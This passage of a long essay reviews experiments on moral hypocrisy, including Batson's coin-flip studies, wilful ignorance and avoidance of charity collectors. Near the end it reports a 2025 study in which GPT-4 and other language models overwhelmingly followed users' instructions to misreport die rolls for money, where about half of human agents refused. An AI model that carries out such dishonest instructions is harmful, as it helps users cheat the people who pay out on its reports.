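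Hanson's case rests mostly on a pattern in when people favour their ideals. *Toward Honest Ideals* lists 16 conditions under which people probably favour them more. Several concern how much an ideal demands, such as when people are talking instead of acting, when the act requires little sacrifice, or when the ideal recommends what they wanted to do anyway. Many others concern the audience. Ideals matter more when other people can see and remember the act, want to tell others about it, can soon reward it, or happen to find that ideal attractive. The list also includes being in the mood to attract a partner and not yet having had one's hypocrisy exposed by experience. Hanson argues that people's lapses would look more random if weakness of will or distraction explained them, whereas they look like a consistent plan for trading off a good image against the sacrifices of acting well.

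The conditions about cost are weak evidence for Hanson's view, because someone with a real but moderate commitment to generosity will also talk about it more than she acts on it, as Kaiser and Wilson's model shows. The conditions about the audience are much better evidence, because a sincere ideal should depend far less on who is watching, but Hanson mostly asserts them. For the effect of romance, he quotes a study in which thoughts of mating made women more helpful in public but not in private. David Shanks and colleagues reported in 2015 that they could not reproduce related effects of romantic thoughts on spending and risk-taking, so this part of his list needs caution.

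Hanson compares the pattern to a company that professes environmentalism but acts on it only when the gain to its image exceeds the cost to its profits. We would call that a cynical public relations strategy even if its spokespeople believed what they said and no single employee knew the whole plan. He thinks we should judge people the same way.

The comparison makes it easier to see how there can be a strategy without a conscious schemer, but it is less convincing about what the strategy is for. We know that companies exist largely to make a profit, and we can check their accounts. We have no such independent evidence of what Anna's strategy is for, and Hanson infers its purpose from the same pattern that he wants it to explain. A company that valued both profit and clean rivers, but profit more, might also skip the most expensive environmental measures. To distinguish it from a company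 that valued only profit, we would have to see which of them took a cheap measure that nobody outside would notice.

### Near and far

Two of Hanson's conditions concern "far" thinking. He took the idea from construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are unlikely or distant in time, space or social relation. When someone asks Anna whether she will give next year, she may think about what kind of person she is, but with the payment page open she thinks about her bank balance. *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals* argues that far thinking is mainly for talking and impressing people, and near thinking for getting things done. Hanson's main source was a journal article reporting that people prompted to think abstractly said they were more willing to go out of their way to recycle a phone battery. People without a prompt answered much like those prompted to think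 concretely, so Hanson concluded that near thinking is the usual state.

His argument holds only if distance makes people think abstractly and abstract thinking brings out their ideals. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the first link with 11,775 participants and 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Participants imagined everyday acts and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. Locking a door, for example, could be putting a key in the lock (concrete) or securing the house (abstract). The researchers varied how distant the acts were, such as whether they would happen tomorrow or next year, or nearby or far away. They measured effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

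| Type of distance | Earlier study's effect | Effect across the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | No direct original | −0.27, or about 0 after a correction |
| Likelihood | No direct original | 0.03 |

The negative result for social distance arose because the abstract descriptions sounded nicer, and participants chose nicer descriptions for people who resembled them. The study's main weakness is that it relied on a single questionnaire. But in pretests, people's answers to the same questionnaire changed strongly when researchers asked them directly to think abstractly, so it could probably have detected a large effect of distance.

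Studies of moral judgment also give the theory little consistent support. Tal Eyal, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope reported in 2008 that people judge distant bad acts more harshly, and distant good acts more favourably, than near ones. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, found the opposite in four experiments, where people made more extreme judgments when they thought concretely. Žeželj and Jokić then ran four larger studies, reported in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014). Distance in time had no systematic effect, social distance had the effect originally reported, and directly prompting abstract thought had the reverse effect. Eyal, Liberman and Trope replied in *Thinking of why a transgression occurred may draw attention to extenuating circumstances* (2014). They tried to explain the reversal within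 their theory but acknowledged that the effects of time were not consistent.

Hanson's *Far is Hypocritical* also cites an experiment in which people in powerful roles condemned cheating by others while cheating more themselves. Investigators later found that Diederik Stapel, one of the experiment's three authors, had fabricated data for dozens of papers. That doesn't show that anything was wrong with this experiment, but it is safer not to rely on it as support for Hanson's case.

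Calderon and colleagues did not test whether abstract thinking favours ideals, so these results don't refute that idea. But they do mean that we shouldn't explain Anna's professed ideals by saying that the occasion for acting was far away. The press-secretary theory can still hold without that explanation, because the conditions about the audience don't depend on it.

### What people dislike about hypocrites

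If professing an ideal wins trust, people should resent those who profess it falsely. Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand tested this in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017). They gave 619 online participants four stories about possible wrongdoing, such as an athlete taking performance-enhancing drugs or a student cheating in an exam. A character who condemned the act seemed more trustworthy and likeable, but only when readers didn't know how that character behaved. In another of their studies, condemning the act improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do it" did.

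Jordan and colleagues then asked 451 people to rate characters who all privately did something wrong, such as downloading music illegally. Those who had condemned the act beforehand scored about 32 on average, those who had falsely denied doing it 36, and those who had said nothing 45. Hypocrites therefore scored slightly worse than liars, but that difference is fragile. A replication with 338 people did not detect it, although the sample was too small to do so reliably. Both studies clearly found that liars scored worse than people who kept quiet.

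The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes a study whose most important test involved "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing without condemning anyone. Confessing to a different but equally serious wrong did not help. This suggests that participants objected to the false impression that hypocrites do not do what they condemn, since the admission helped only when it corrected that impression.

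O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020), in *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, showed that deception can't fully explain why people condemn hypocrisy. In seven experiments with 3,468 participants, people read about workers in "sin industries" who secretly did good. A tobacco seller who gave anonymously to an anti-smoking cause seemed more hypocritical than one who gave to an anti-obesity cause. Because the gift was secret, it could not have deceived anyone, but participants thought the seller had done too little to earn a clear conscience. People seem to punish undeserved self-approval as well as undeserved praise.

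All these experiments concern judgments of other people, usually fictional ones. They show that condemning wrongdoing can earn trust, which gives people a motive to condemn it, but they don't show how many people act on that motive. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan describe an argument by Robb Willer and colleagues that real enforcers of a norm get undeserved credit, because audiences see them as more sincere although they are more likely to have broken the norm in private.

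If admitting a lapse does people so little harm, it is puzzling that they don't do it more often. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* offers a possible explanation, based on six studies with 3,545 participants. People who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and acted on that view, could face more social disapproval than hypocrites who said it never is. An honest hypocrite upholds the standard while admitting to breaking it, whereas someone who defends occasional lies lowers the standard. Anna may therefore do better to say "I should give far more than I do" than "I think $40 is enough", even if she believes the second.

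### How punishment can make claims believable

Jeffers and Schaefer argue in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* (2025) that disapproval of hypocrites keeps moral talk informative. They imagine a vegan organisation that wants to hire a committed vegan. An applicant gets a payoff of 1 if hired and 0 if not. The employer gets 1 for hiring a real vegan, 0 for hiring a meat-eater, and between 0 and 1 for hiring nobody.

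Suppose 60% of applicants are vegan, and the employer values hiring a vegan at 1, hiring a meat-eater at 0, and leaving the job empty at 0.7. If lying has no consequences, everyone claims to be vegan. Hiring someone is then worth 0.6 on average, so the employer hires nobody and the real vegans lose out too. Now suppose the job is worth 1 to any applicant, and a false claim brings an expected loss of reputation worth 1.5. A meat-eater who lies and gets the job ends up with 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from telling the truth. Only vegans then claim to be vegan, so the employer can believe them, and the employer's average outcome rises from 0.7 to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. Meat-eaters stop lying when the expected loss exceeds 1, the value of the job. If only one liar in ten is caught, the loss from being caught must be more than ten times the value of the job.

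The model explains why people condemn hypocrisy even when they object to neither the words nor the deed alone. Both smokers and non-smokers object to a chain-smoker who lectures others about smoking. If her good words could make up for her conduct, those words would no longer be evidence of how she was likely to behave.

Jeffers and Schaefer present this as a theory that still needs testing. They accept that no realistic punishment would deter everyone, since people who care little about their reputation will go on lying. The model also doesn't account for Anna if she is sincere but too weak-willed to live up to her ideal. Her friends can't distinguish her from a fake, so she risks the same punishment and may decide to keep her ideal to herself. Someone who doesn't care about generosity may start giving just to avoid exposure. Punishment can therefore make what people say a better guide to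 what they do, without making either a better guide to their motives.

### Ideals that impress people can still be sincere

Even if these theories are right about where ideals come from, people may not hold their ideals in order to impress others. Anna may now want to be generous for other reasons, even if natural selection favoured people who professed generosity and her parents praised her for sharing because they wanted others to like her. Parental love probably evolved because it helped to spread the parents' genes, but parents don't love their children for the sake of their genes. Similarly, a boy whose parents made him learn the piano to impress the neighbours may end up playing for hours when nobody can hear him.

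The Bénabou–Tirole equation preserves this distinction. The value a person puts on giving for its own sake, v, could come from empathy, a taste for giving or a moral principle, and Bénabou and Tirole say its source doesn't matter to the model. An evolutionary explanation of Anna's high v doesn't make it a concern for her image.

Trivers's premise that faking is tiring and easy to detect might even favour sincerity, because the easiest way to seem generous for decades may be to actually be generous. The economist Robert Frank argued similarly in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt and sympathy can make people trustworthy even when they could cheat safely, and that they gain in the long run because others recognise this and want to deal with them.

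Hanson could accept all this and still be right about most people, because his list describes when ideals influence people now, whatever their origin.

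## Testing with a chance to cheat in private

Daniel Batson tested whether ideals lose their influence in private by reminding people of a standard of fairness, leaving them alone with a small reason to break it, and counting how many did. Many later experiments on moral hypocrisy copy or adapt his method.

### Two tasks and a coin

Suppose Anna volunteers for one of these experiments. The experimenter describes two tasks. One is easy and can earn her a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, while the other is dull and earns nothing. Anna must take one task and give the other to another participant, whom she will never meet and who won't find out that she made the decision. She decides alone, behind a closed door.

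*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reported three small studies of this kind with 80 female undergraduates. In the first, the experimenter said nothing about morality, and 16 of 20 participants gave themselves the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral. According to Sie, those who took the better task rated the morality of their choice at 4.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, while those who gave it away rated theirs at 8.4.

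These people were selfish but didn't pretend otherwise, so the next study gave participants a way to look fair. The instructions said that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and supplied a coin that participants could flip if they wished. Ten of the 20 flipped it. Nine of them took the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't flip. Flipping the coin made no visible difference to who got the better task, but those who took it after flipping rated their decision as more moral, at 7.11 on average, against 3.56 for those who took it without flipping.

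In the last study, participants could let the experimenter assign the tasks instead. They were significantly more likely to accept the experimenter's assignment when it gave them the better task.

### How many of them cheated?

Of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes of ten fair coin tosses, ten have exactly nine wins and one has ten, so the chance of at least nine wins is 11/1024, or about 1%. It is therefore very unlikely that all ten coin users tossed once and obeyed the result. Some probably ignored it, tossed again until they won, or never tossed at all.

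To estimate how many, suppose that everyone who wins the toss takes the better task, and that a share *c* of those who lose takes it anyway. Half of the coin users should win, so the expected share taking the better task is:

0.5 + 0.5c

If that share is 90%, then c = 0.8. On this estimate, five of the ten won fairly, four lost and cheated, and one lost and accepted the dull task.

Ten people are too few to estimate c precisely. If only half of all losers were willing to cheat, a group of ten would report nine or more wins about 24% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval for 9 wins out of 10 is about 56% to nearly 100%, so c could be between 0.11 and almost 1. The study is good evidence that somebody cheated, but a larger group might have shown that most losers were honest.

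Batson found similar results in several variations, which makes a fluke less likely. In one that Sie describes, participants knew that the other person would hear how they had made the decision. The share who used the coin rose from 50% to 80%, but the tasks were divided no more fairly. The extra coin users seem to have cared more about the other person hearing that they had used a coin than about following its result.

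### Labels, a mirror and a hidden observer

If Anna loses the toss and takes the better task anyway, she needs some way to avoid feeling bad about it. Batson considered two. She could misperceive what she did, for example by flipping the coin before deciding which side means what. Or she could know what she did but avoid comparing it with her standard of fairness.

In the 1999 paper *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson's team tried to block each way participants might deceive themselves. They labelled the sides of the coin to show who would get the better task, but coin users still took it more often than a fair coin would allow. The team then put a mirror in front of participants, because earlier research suggested that people who see themselves become more aware of falling short of their standards. Coin users now took the better task exactly half the time. Batson and Collins (2011), in another work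 called *Moral Hypocrisy*, concluded that people deceive themselves by avoiding comparing their behaviour with their standards, and that the evidence does not support misperception.

I don't think the labels rule out misperception, since Anna could lose with a labelled coin, tell herself the toss was clumsy, and toss again until she won.

 Experiments that record every toss have since caught people doing this.

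In a further experiment with the mirror, the researchers left out the reminder about fairness. Participants no longer acted more fairly, but adjusted their standards to fit what they had done. Some said that taking the better task was the moral choice. The result fits both Batson's view that this was another form of hypocrisy and Sie's suggestion that the mirror may have made people think more honestly about whether fairness required anything of them.

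The mirror's effect may also be fragile. Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, put 161 university students through Batson's dilemma and found the same hypocritical pattern, but mirrors made no difference. Defever had suspected that mirrors make people feel that someone else is watching, in which case Batson's participants might have been protecting their reputation. The experiment couldn't settle whether this was right, because its mirrors had no effect to explain. There is also evidence that mirrors affect people differently in different cultures.

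The high moral ratings that coin users gave themselves might also have come from honest winners, who had every reason to feel good. For a 2002 paper also called *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen separated the cheats from the honest winners by secretly watching the coin through a tiny gap in the paper covering a window. The cheats rated the morality of their decision at 5.56 on average, compared with 3.89 for people who took the better task without flipping, so honest winners could not explain the whole difference. In a companion study, the team found no support for the idea that people cheated because the social standard wasn't prominent enough in their minds.

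Still, 5.56 is barely above the middle of the scale. The cheats seem to have thought their conduct passable, and better than openly favoring themselves. They also gave these ratings to an experimenter who, as far as they knew, couldn't tell that they had cheated, so the ratings might reflect either self-deception or an effort to hide the cheating.

### Did the experimenter create the hypocrisy?

The main criticism of Batson's work is that participants were trying to cooperate with confusing instructions. Fernandez-Dols, Aguilar and colleagues (2010), in *Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants?*, point out that the situation is zero-sum, since one person can get the better task only if the other doesn't. People commonly accept self-interest in such situations, and the experimenter seems to invite it by letting participants choose in private. But the experimenter also recommends flipping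 a coin, a *supererogatory* act (good but beyond duty), and later asks participants to rate the morality of their choice. A cooperative person might therefore act on self-interest in private and politely praise the coin flip afterwards. When the researchers removed either demand, the apparent hypocrisy disappeared.

Batson could easily explain why hypocrisy disappears when nobody suggests a fair method, since participants then have no fairness to fake. It is harder for him to explain why it also disappears without the invitation to self-interest, because people who just want to avoid the downside of being fair shouldn't need an invitation.

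The criticism is strongest against the study without a coin. As in Sie's everyday examples, people can admit that they could have done better even if they faked nothing. Sie also cites work by Tanner and Carlston, who found that people predict their own behaviour more accurately when researchers ask separately what they would do in an ideal world and what they would really do. Some people who seem to profess false ideals may be saying what they would do in an ideal world.

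It is much less convincing as an account of the coin users. If Anna thinks she is entitled to the better task, she can take it without flipping, as many participants did. When she flips, loses and takes it anyway, she appears fair without giving up the better task. She may be doing this to please the experimenter, but it is still moral hypocrisy in Batson's sense. The critics have a stronger point about where the standard came from. The experimenter supplied it a few minutes earlier, and participants may never have thought of equal chances for strangers as one of their own ideals.

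### A coin that nobody can rig

Some people who used the coin may have planned to cheat all along. Others may have meant to follow the toss but given in when they lost, which would be weakness of will or overpowered integrity. Researchers can help distinguish these cases by offering a toss that participants can't control.

In an unpublished experiment that Sie describes, Batson's team let participants flip the coin themselves or have the experimenter do it. Of those who chose to use the coin, 80% left the toss to the experimenter, which suggests they meant to accept the result. When the researchers added mild electric shocks for doing badly at the worse task, the share leaving the toss to the experimenter fell to 25%, and half the participants took the better task without any toss.

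In another paper titled *Moral hypocrisy*, Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014) found much less willingness to accept a binding toss. They used the dictator game, in which one person divides some money and another has to accept the division. According to *Personal values and moral motivation* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, each dictator had €10 and could keep €8, split the money evenly, or flip a coin marked "8/2" on one side and "5/5" on the other. Of 64 dictators, 26 chose the coin, and all 26 ended up with €8. The chance of 26 fair flips all landing on "8/2" is about one in 67 million. In a separate experiment with a coin that nobody could rig, only four of 32 dictators chose to flip. Lönnqvist and his co-authors concluded that hypocrites consciously manage the impression they make and do not deceive themselves.

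The fall from 41% to 13% suggests that most people who used the coin liked it because they could ignore the result. The 28 people who refused the binding coin didn't necessarily lack integrity, because a dictator who wants to be fair can split the money evenly instead of flipping a coin that might give her €8. Batson's participants couldn't share the better task, so a coin was the fairest method they had.

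The result also doesn't show that the cheats knew what they were doing. On Trivers's theory, people can hide a motive from themselves and still act on it. Anna might prefer a coin because she can rig it, while sincerely believing that she just likes coins. The experiment is better evidence of what attracted people to the coin than of whether they were aware of that attraction.

### Larger samples

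In *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019) ran the test online with far more people. Participants divided a 5-minute and a 20-minute arithmetic task between themselves and an anonymous partner. They could take the short task, take the long one, or flip their own coin at home. The table applies the earlier formula to these results and to the smaller experiments.

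| Experiment | Coin users who took the better option | Estimated share of losers who cheated | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batson, 1997 | 9 of 10 | 80% | 11% to almost 100% |
| Lönnqvist and colleagues, rigged coin possible | 26 of 26 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| Dong and colleagues, Study 1 | 69 of 101 | 37% | 17% to 54% |
| Dong and colleagues, Study 3 | 168 of 242 | 39% | 26% to 50% |

In the online samples, about six in ten losers did the long task even though nobody could have caught them cheating. Batson's original result is compatible with a rate that low, but the dictators' result is not. This may be because the dictators were dividing cash, or because people who wanted to be fair had already chosen the even split, leaving the others to use the coin.

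Most of the selfishness in these experiments was also quite open. In Dong and colleagues' preregistered Study 3, 321 of 607 people took the short task without using the coin. About 121 of the 242 coin users should have won the short task fairly, and the other 47 or so who took it, 8% of everyone in the study, lost and cheated. Roughly as many were probably willing to cheat but happened to win. Moral hypocrisy is clearly real, but it was far less common here than openly taking the better task.

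### From a group to one person

When people flip a coin in private and report the result, a group's results can show that some of them cheated, but not which ones. Suppose Anna reports that she won. Even if 80% of losers cheat, five of every nine people who report a win are telling the truth, so the chance that she cheated is only 44%. If 39% of losers cheat, the chance falls to 28%. Winning fairly wouldn't show that she is honest either, because she may have been ready to cheat if she lost. If 80% of losers cheat, about 89% of people who report a win either cheated or would have been willing to if they had lost. If 39% of losers cheat, the figure is about 56%.

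One solution is to give every participant the losing result. In their Study 2, Dong and colleagues replaced the coin with a computerised randomiser that always assigned the long task, so anyone who started the short task had ignored the result. Of 233 people, 205 (88%) did so, more than twice the rate estimated from the coins. The instructions made the chance to cheat obvious, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have found the randomiser ambiguous. It may also be easier to ignore a message on a screen than to lie about a coin.

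In *Cheaters, Liars, or Both?*, Pascual-Ezama, Prelec and colleagues secretly recorded participants' coin tosses. People used their own phones to toss a virtual coin, on a suggested website or a similar one of their choice, and earned an extra $5 if they reported white. The researchers had built the suggested website and could match its records to each report. They assumed that anyone who reported white within five seconds without visiting the site hadn't tossed. They excluded 28 people who took longer and might have used another site or a real coin.

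The table leaves out the people who got white on their first toss, since their reports reveal nothing about their honesty.

| What the person did | In the laboratory (52 people) | Online (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Got black and reported black | 41% | 37% |
| Got black, tossed again until white, and reported white | 17% | 7% |
| Got black and reported white | 23% | 7% |
| Reported white without tossing | 19% | 49% |

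These records can also be used to check the formula. In the laboratory, 77% of people reported white, which implies that 55% of losers cheated. By direct count, 59% of those who hadn't won fairly cheated. Online, the formula gave 60% and the direct count gave 63%.

Some people toss the coin and then lie about the result, though they could have lied without tossing it. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues suggest that these people may hope to win without lying, or may expect to be honest when they toss. People who keep tossing until they get white have broken a rule, but they can still tell themselves that they reported something they saw. We would expect this from people who want to think well of themselves and welcome an excuse, since someone who cared only about the experimenter's opinion could skip the toss.

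The researchers also ran a version with a die, which paid the number of dollars rolled, except that a six paid nothing, so a five paid the most. Excluding people who fairly rolled a five, 64% of the laboratory group and 57% of the online group were honest. Some of the dishonest participants claimed less than the maximum, perhaps to protect their self-image.

Even these designs test only one decision with one amount of money at stake. Someone who gives up $5 to report a toss truthfully might lie for $500. Because everybody in these experiments was supposed to toss the coin, nobody could use it to display a commitment to fairness. Researchers can identify cheats and liars from the records, but Batson's hidden observer and Dong's fixed randomiser come closer to identifying individual hypocrites in Batson's sense.

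### Do stated values predict private fairness?

None of these results shows directly whether people's ideals are sincere. For that, we need to know whether people who profess an ideal behave differently in private from people who don't.

Batson's team found that scores for personal moral responsibility did not predict whether people acted morally. Their 2002 study found no sign that people who won the coin flip honestly were hiding a link between the two. Dong and colleagues measured *moral identity*, which is how important it is to someone to be caring, fair, honest and so on. In Study 3, each extra point on a seven-point scale raised the odds of making a fair-looking first choice by about a third, but moral identity had no detectable effect on what coin users did next. They concluded that moral identity motivates people to appear moral rather than to be moral.

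That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The estimate for private behaviour came from only the 242 people who used the coin, and its margin of error includes an effect as large as the public one. In Study 2, people with a stronger moral identity did cheat less, although Dong and colleagues suspect that some of them doubted that their behaviour was private. Lönnqvist and colleagues found that people who valued *universalism*, or concern for the welfare of everyone and of nature, were more likely to act with integrity, and that those who valued conformity were more likely to be hypocrites. So it may matter which values people profess, as well as how strongly they profess them.

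Studies of moral judgment give some support to the sceptics. *Being good to look good* (Dong, Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) found that people who described themselves as more moral judged other people's wrongs more harshly than their own, particularly if they cared a lot about their reputation. A 2026 Chinese study, *似德非德,何以育德?*, found a larger double standard among participants who had just written about themselves using moral words. But people who judge themselves too leniently can still be honest when nobody is looking.

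In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) wrote that his experiments had produced little evidence of moral integrity. That seems fair for his own small samples, but many people in the later experiments accepted a loss they could have avoided by cheating in secret. Large studies of lying also find that many people prefer to be honest. Some of these people may have been honest so that they could think well of themselves, which a private test can't rule out.

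Cheating doesn't prove that an ideal is insincere either, since Anna might lose the toss, take the better task anyway and feel ashamed. A better sign would be whether she asks the experimenter to flip the coin for her next time. She would have a very good reason to ask if she wanted to be fair but didn't trust herself, and no reason if she only wanted to look fair, because she would be giving up the chance to cheat.

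## Testing with a quiet way out

Someone who asks the experimenter to flip the coin gives up a chance to cheat, but people also give up chances to do good. Suppose Anna sees a charity collector at the corner and crosses the road, though she knows she would have given him $10 if he had spoken to her. If she wanted to be generous even when nobody knew, it would be odd for her to avoid the chance, and odder still to pay to avoid it.

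Researchers can turn this into a test by giving people a discreet way to avoid a situation where their ideal applies. Weakness of will doesn't explain this avoidance well, because Anna decides beforehand to avoid the situation rather than faltering once she is in it. But she may have other reasons for crossing the road, and some of them are decent.

### Paying a dollar to leave

In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gave 40 students $10 each to divide with an anonymous student in the same room. The other student would receive a sheet explaining the game, and so would know that somebody had been given $10 to share. After the dividers wrote down their splits, the researchers unexpectedly offered to let them take $9 and leave instead. The other student would then get nothing and never hear about the game. Eleven of the 40 accepted.

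If people care only about who gets how much money, this choice makes no sense. A selfish person could keep the whole $10, and someone who cared even slightly about the other student could keep $9 and give away $1. The 11 who left paid a dollar so that a stranger wouldn't know there had been money to share.

In a second study, nine of 21 dividers took the same offer. Another 24 played a private version, in which the other student would receive any money with a note thanking them for their time and no hint that somebody had chosen to give it. Only one of the 24 took the $9. People who leave because they dislike making the decision, or because they think the experimenter wants them to, should have left the private game too.

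Dana and colleagues suggest a formula for people who leave. If a divider gives away *m* dollars and thinks that the other student expects *e*, her satisfaction is:

10 − m − α × |e − m|

Here α (alpha) is how much it bothers her to give less than the other student expects. Suppose the other student expects $5. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 5α to her and giving $5 is worth 5, so she gives if α is above 1. Leaving is worth 9, because the other student then doesn't know about the money and expects none of it. Leaving is always better than giving $5, and it is better than keeping everything if α is above 0.2. Generous and stingy dividers may therefore both pay to leave, and in these experiments both did.

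The formula can't explain people who gave and stayed. Of the 61 dividers in the ordinary game, 43 first wrote down a gift. Seventeen of them took it back by leaving, and 26 (43% of all dividers) stayed and gave it. In the private game, 13 of 24 (54%) gave something to a person who would never know it was a gift. The groups are small, but both methods suggest that roughly half the students would give without needing the recipient to know. They may still have given to think well of themselves.

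Dana and colleagues also describe a 1973 experiment by Samuel Gaertner that shows how easily a simpler test could miss avoidance. A caller whose accent suggested he was Black phoned white liberals and conservatives, pretended to have misdialled with his last dime, and asked them to ring a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

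### Choosing not to look

Anna can also avoid an occasion by not finding out that it is one, for example by not reading the evaluation of her favourite charity. Researchers call this *wilful ignorance* and the excuse it gives her *moral wiggle room*.

Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007) introduced the standard experiment. People chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. One option would give another person $5 and the other would give that person $1. Each arrangement was equally likely, and people could click a button for free to see which one they had. In a separate group that could see from the start that A would give the other person only $1, about three-quarters chose B. Of the 32 people who had to click to find out, 14 (44%) didn't click.

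That result has held up well. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies of the game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a wider meta-analysis, covered 6,531 participants and 56 comparisons. Forty percent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

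In their meta-analysis, Vu and colleagues found signs that people avoid information to protect a good opinion of themselves, as the self-signalling model would predict. Laziness doesn't explain everything, because some people stay ignorant even when it costs them money. Grossman and Hua report that people readily look at the information once ignorance no longer gives them an excuse for a selfish choice. Researchers have also found wilful ignorance in double-blind experiments, which suggests that people aren't only trying to look good to the experimenter. But the meta-analysis could not rule out inattention, as Big Think noted.

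The selfish choices people make without clicking don't help settle this. If Anna hasn't clicked, A pays her a dollar more and is just as likely as B to be good for the other person. She would be silly not to choose A, whatever her reason for not clicking.

To separate the reasons, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, had the same people play three versions:

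| Who could gain or lose | Why someone might not look | Share who didn't look |
|---|---|---|
| The participant and a charity | An excuse to be selfish, dislike of hard choices, inattention | 22.5% |
| Two charities, with a choice between fairness and a larger total | Dislike of hard choices, inattention | 20.4% |
| One charity, with one option simply better | Inattention | 13.5% |

People were almost as likely to avoid information when their own money wasn't at stake. People who looked in both of the other versions accounted for 41% of the refusals to look in the first. Of these people, 43% chose selfishly even when they could see everything, so they hardly needed an excuse. About 52% behaved as the excuse theory predicts, choosing generously when they could see the charity's payoff and selfishly when they could avoid seeing it. Only about a fifth of all refusals in the first version (52%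 of 41%) therefore clearly fit the theory.

The estimate of a fifth is probably too low, since someone who finds the experiment dull may still welcome an excuse to be selfish. In a broader count, 17% of participants switched from a generous choice to a selfish one when the charity's payoff was hidden, and only 3% switched the other way. Some people exploit ignorance, but a person who didn't click may not have been paying attention.

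The layout of the screen can also change the result. Ignorance rates in Grossman and Hua's 14 studies ranged from 16% to 73%. In one experiment, the rate fell sharply when people had to actively choose whether to look, and fell further when the information appeared unless they declined it. Studies in Norway, and some involving donations or trust, found no effect. We can therefore infer little about Anna from her failure to click, unless she had to act or pay to stay ignorant.

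### Warning people about a fundraiser

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, tested whether people avoid door-to-door fundraisers. Between April and October 2008, their fundraisers visited 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. Some collected for La Rabida, a well-liked local children's hospital, and others for a little-known hazard research centre in North Carolina. Some households had no warning, while others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. Some flyers also had a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

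People who enjoy giving should make sure to be in, and people who give only because they hate to refuse should make sure not to be. These are the unadjusted results for both charities together:

| | No warning | Flyer | Flyer with a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 3,166 | 3,432 | 1,070 |
| Opened the door | 41% | 38% | 34% |
| Gave in person | 6.3% | 5.9% | 5.1% |

The researchers didn't run every version on every day, so they adjusted for the date, the place and the fundraiser. After that adjustment, the plain flyer made no difference to the share of households that gave, while the flyer with a box cut that share by about two percentage points, or roughly a third. Almost all of the drop was in gifts of $10 or less.

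The adjustment matters a lot. In the raw figures for La Rabida, a larger share of households gave when they had a box to tick (7.9%) than when they had no warning (6.8%). The adjusted fall in giving is statistically significant at the 5% level for the two charities together, but not for either one alone. The evidence that people avoided the door is much stronger than the evidence on how much this reduced giving.

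DellaVigna and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results. They estimated that refusing a fundraiser in person felt as bad as losing $3.75 for La Rabida and $1.44 for the research centre, and that about half of the donors would have preferred no visit. The model also implies that 75% of La Rabida's donors and 85% of the research centre's would have given something without any pressure. That includes nearly half of the 48% of La Rabida donors who would rather have missed the visit, and about two-thirds of the equivalent group for the research centre. Wanting to avoid the visit therefore doesn't show that a donor was insincere. A person who would happily give $2 may avoid a fundraiser because she would feel she had to give $5 in person.

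### Leaving it to a machine

People can also let someone else deal with the occasion instead of avoiding it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 people earned one cent for each spot reported across ten die rolls. Reporting a six every time earned 60 cents, while honest reports earned 35 cents on average. One group reported the rolls themselves, and three groups gave instructions to a machine that reported for them.

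About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among people who wrote out what the machine should report for each roll, and to about 50% among those who picked a set of example reports for it to learn from. The last group turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them get the money without ever telling the machine to lie, and about 15% of them chose full accuracy.

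The drop from 95% to 15% probably overstates how many people wanted an excuse. Köbis and colleagues counted anyone who set the dial below full accuracy as cheating at least partially, and some of those people may not have had a false report in mind. People who reported for themselves may also have suspected that the researchers could check their rolls. More importantly, in a second study with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did so whichever type of instruction was available. People used the vague dial to cheat once they had it, but they don't seem to have sought it out, whereas the students in the exit game paid for their way out.

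The vagueness seems to have mattered more than the use of a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they classed about a quarter of them as dishonest, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from a machine than from a human. When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, although complying would have earned them money, but GPT-4 and three other language models of that period overwhelmingly complied.

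### Decent reasons to stay away

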